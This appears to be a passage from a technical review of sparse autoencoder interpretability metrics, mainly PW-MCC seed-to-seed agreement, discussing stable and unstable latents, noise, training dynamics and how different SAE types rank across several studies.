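PW-MCC also ignores the encoder, so shuffling the decoder directions among the latents would leave the score unchanged, as it does for GT-MCC. Paulo and Belrose's method should detect the shuffle if only one of the SAEs is shuffled, because matching latents by encoder would then give different pairs than matching them by decoder. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separately measures whether two runs use the same latents on the same inputs.

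A latent can have the correct direction and still have no effect on the network. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found such latents with a similarity of about 1.000 to a true feature. They made up 9% of the recovered features in an excellent SAE and up to 77% in a degraded one.

### Runs that disagree without failing

Low agreement is also ambiguous. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, interprets an average similarity of about 0.35 as a sign that different seeds find different but equally valid decompositions. Depending on the number of dimensions, 0.35 may not be much better than chance, which was about 0.30 in Liu's 128-dimensional network.

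Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the best evidence that disagreement between training runs doesn't always indicate a fault. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each and k = 64. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if some decoder direction in that run had a similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. About 52% of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

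Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to allow for how rarely the unstable ones fire, still did far less damage to reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. PW-MCC gives all latents equal weight, so unimportant latents can lower the score considerably.

The unstable latents also tended to lie in the same part of the activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic example of how this could happen, with 100 features in 32 dimensions and 20 of those features in a single plane. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane can be combined to make every vector in it, so an SAE can reconstruct those features without learning their exact directions. Different runs found the plane but learned different directions within it. Features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run.

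The evidence is less clear in GPT-2 than in the synthetic example. By the researchers' measure, the unstable latents spread over the equivalent of 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a typical direction's squared length, so some overlap between runs isn't surprising. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they haven't shown that all unstable latents arise this way.

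A researcher who needs the individual features should still count disagreement within the plane as a failure, because the true features have definite directions. But if the model uses the whole plane to represent something continuous, such as the time of day, there may be no correct set of directions for the runs to agree on.

Agreement does well on one control that automated interpretation fails. Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents were stable across runs, even though automated interpretation could still give them high scores. Agreement is therefore useful for distinguishing these SAEs from those trained on a real model, even though it can't identify the true features.

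### Increasing through training

As training continued, PW-MCC rose steadily for all seven types of SAE that Song and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M. Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap increased with training. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the share of unstable latents fell at first but levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens, so longer training probably won't produce complete agreement.

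The metric did decline once on synthetic data, when the features also got worse. In the test with eight dimensions, the standard SAE's score peaked at 0.72 and then fell to 0.63, and its GT-MCC fell with it. This is direct evidence that more training can make features worse, at least in a very small SAE.

A rise in agreement can also be misleading. Liu found that restarting latents that had stopped firing raised agreement to 0.888 early in training, but agreement then dropped below the level reached without restarts. The early rise may have occurred because both runs restarted latents from similar inputs, which would give them a shared starting point again. Absorption can also get worse while overlap grows. This happened in Ghosh and colleagues' BatchTopK SAEs, though they measured overlap with an SAE trained on more data, not with one from another seed.

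### Noise

PW-MCC has no reseed noise in Chanin's sense, because comparing the same two SAEs always gives the same score. Its noise comes from which training runs the researcher compares. Song and colleagues say two or three runs are enough for a stable average in their experience. They did two runs on Gemma-2-2b, which gives only one score, so the noise can't be estimated.

Adding runs helps less than one would expect from the number of pairs. Nine runs make 36 pairs, but each run appears in eight of them, so one unusual run affects all eight scores. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* therefore treats the pairs as dependent.

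The usual experiments also keep the training data in the same order for every run. Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues, changed only the starting weights. Agreement could be lower if the order changed as well.

### Separating SAE types

On Pythia-160M, PW-MCC ranges from 0.47 for standard SAEs to 0.82 for TopK, so it can clearly separate some SAE types. Nobody appears to have tested whether it can separate similar variants. Chanin's 12 released Matryoshka runs, three for each variant, would let a researcher test this with fairly little compute. The three pairs of runs within a variant overlap, so their scores aren't independent and the ordinary F test wouldn't apply. The researcher could instead regroup the 12 runs at random many times and check how often the groups differ as much as the real variants do.

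Sparsity may explain some of the differences. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 62% of latents were stable in TopK SAEs with k = 32, but only 50% with k = 80. Song and colleagues tested k from 20 to 640. On Pythia, their TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs all had the highest agreement between training runs at k = 20, the smallest value tested. They still recommend using PW-MCC to choose k.

Their evidence for this recommendation is a synthetic test in which recovery was best when k equalled the true number of active features. However, the graph shows GT-MCC, not PW-MCC. The spark condition also can't hold in this test, which has eight active features in eight dimensions, because any nine directions in that space include one that is a weighted sum of the others.

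PW-MCC may also rank SAEs in the wrong order. Matryoshka SAEs came fourth of seven by PW-MCC on Pythia and fifth on Gemma, but they had the best GT-MCC on SynthSAEBench. The language models may differ from the synthetic data, or PW-MCC may penalize Matryoshka SAEs unfairly. The most important missing test is to calculate PW-MCC for SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench from several seeds, which would show whether it ranks architectures correctly on data with a hierarchy.

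### Internal consistency

The matching rule makes little difference. When Gerasimov and colleagues let several latents share a partner, the matched latents were nearly the same as with one-to-one matching. Changing the similarity threshold changed the number of stable latents but not the ranking of the SAE types.

Switching from an average to a count could matter more, because it can change which recipe scores higher. Suppose one recipe gives 80% identical pairs and 20% with a similarity of 0.1, while another gives every pair a similarity of 0.75. The first has the higher average, at 0.82, but the second has more pairs above 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports an average and two kinds of count, so readers can see when the ranking changes.

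The largest inconsistency is between studies. This table compares Song and colleagues' PW-MCC scores with the share of stable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found on GPT-2 with an L0 of about 60:

| SAE type | PW-MCC, Pythia-160M | PW-MCC, Gemma-2-2b | Stable latents, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 | 52% |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 | 52% |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 | 62% |
| Standard | 0.47 | 0.57 | 81% |

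Standard SAEs are the least consistent type in one study and the most consistent in the other. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between standard SAEs than between TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. The studies used different language models, and Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave each type its highest PW-MCC, so the SAEs they compared didn't all have the same L0.

Latents that almost never fire may be another reason. They get little training, so they probably stay close to their random starting directions and match badly between runs. If half of an SAE's latents agree at 0.9 and the other half at 0.1, its PW-MCC is 0.5. Song and colleagues' standard and JumpReLU SAEs had many rarely active latents on Pythia, while Gerasimov and colleagues added a term to the training loss that revives them. Rescoring both sets of SAEs without these latents would test this explanation.
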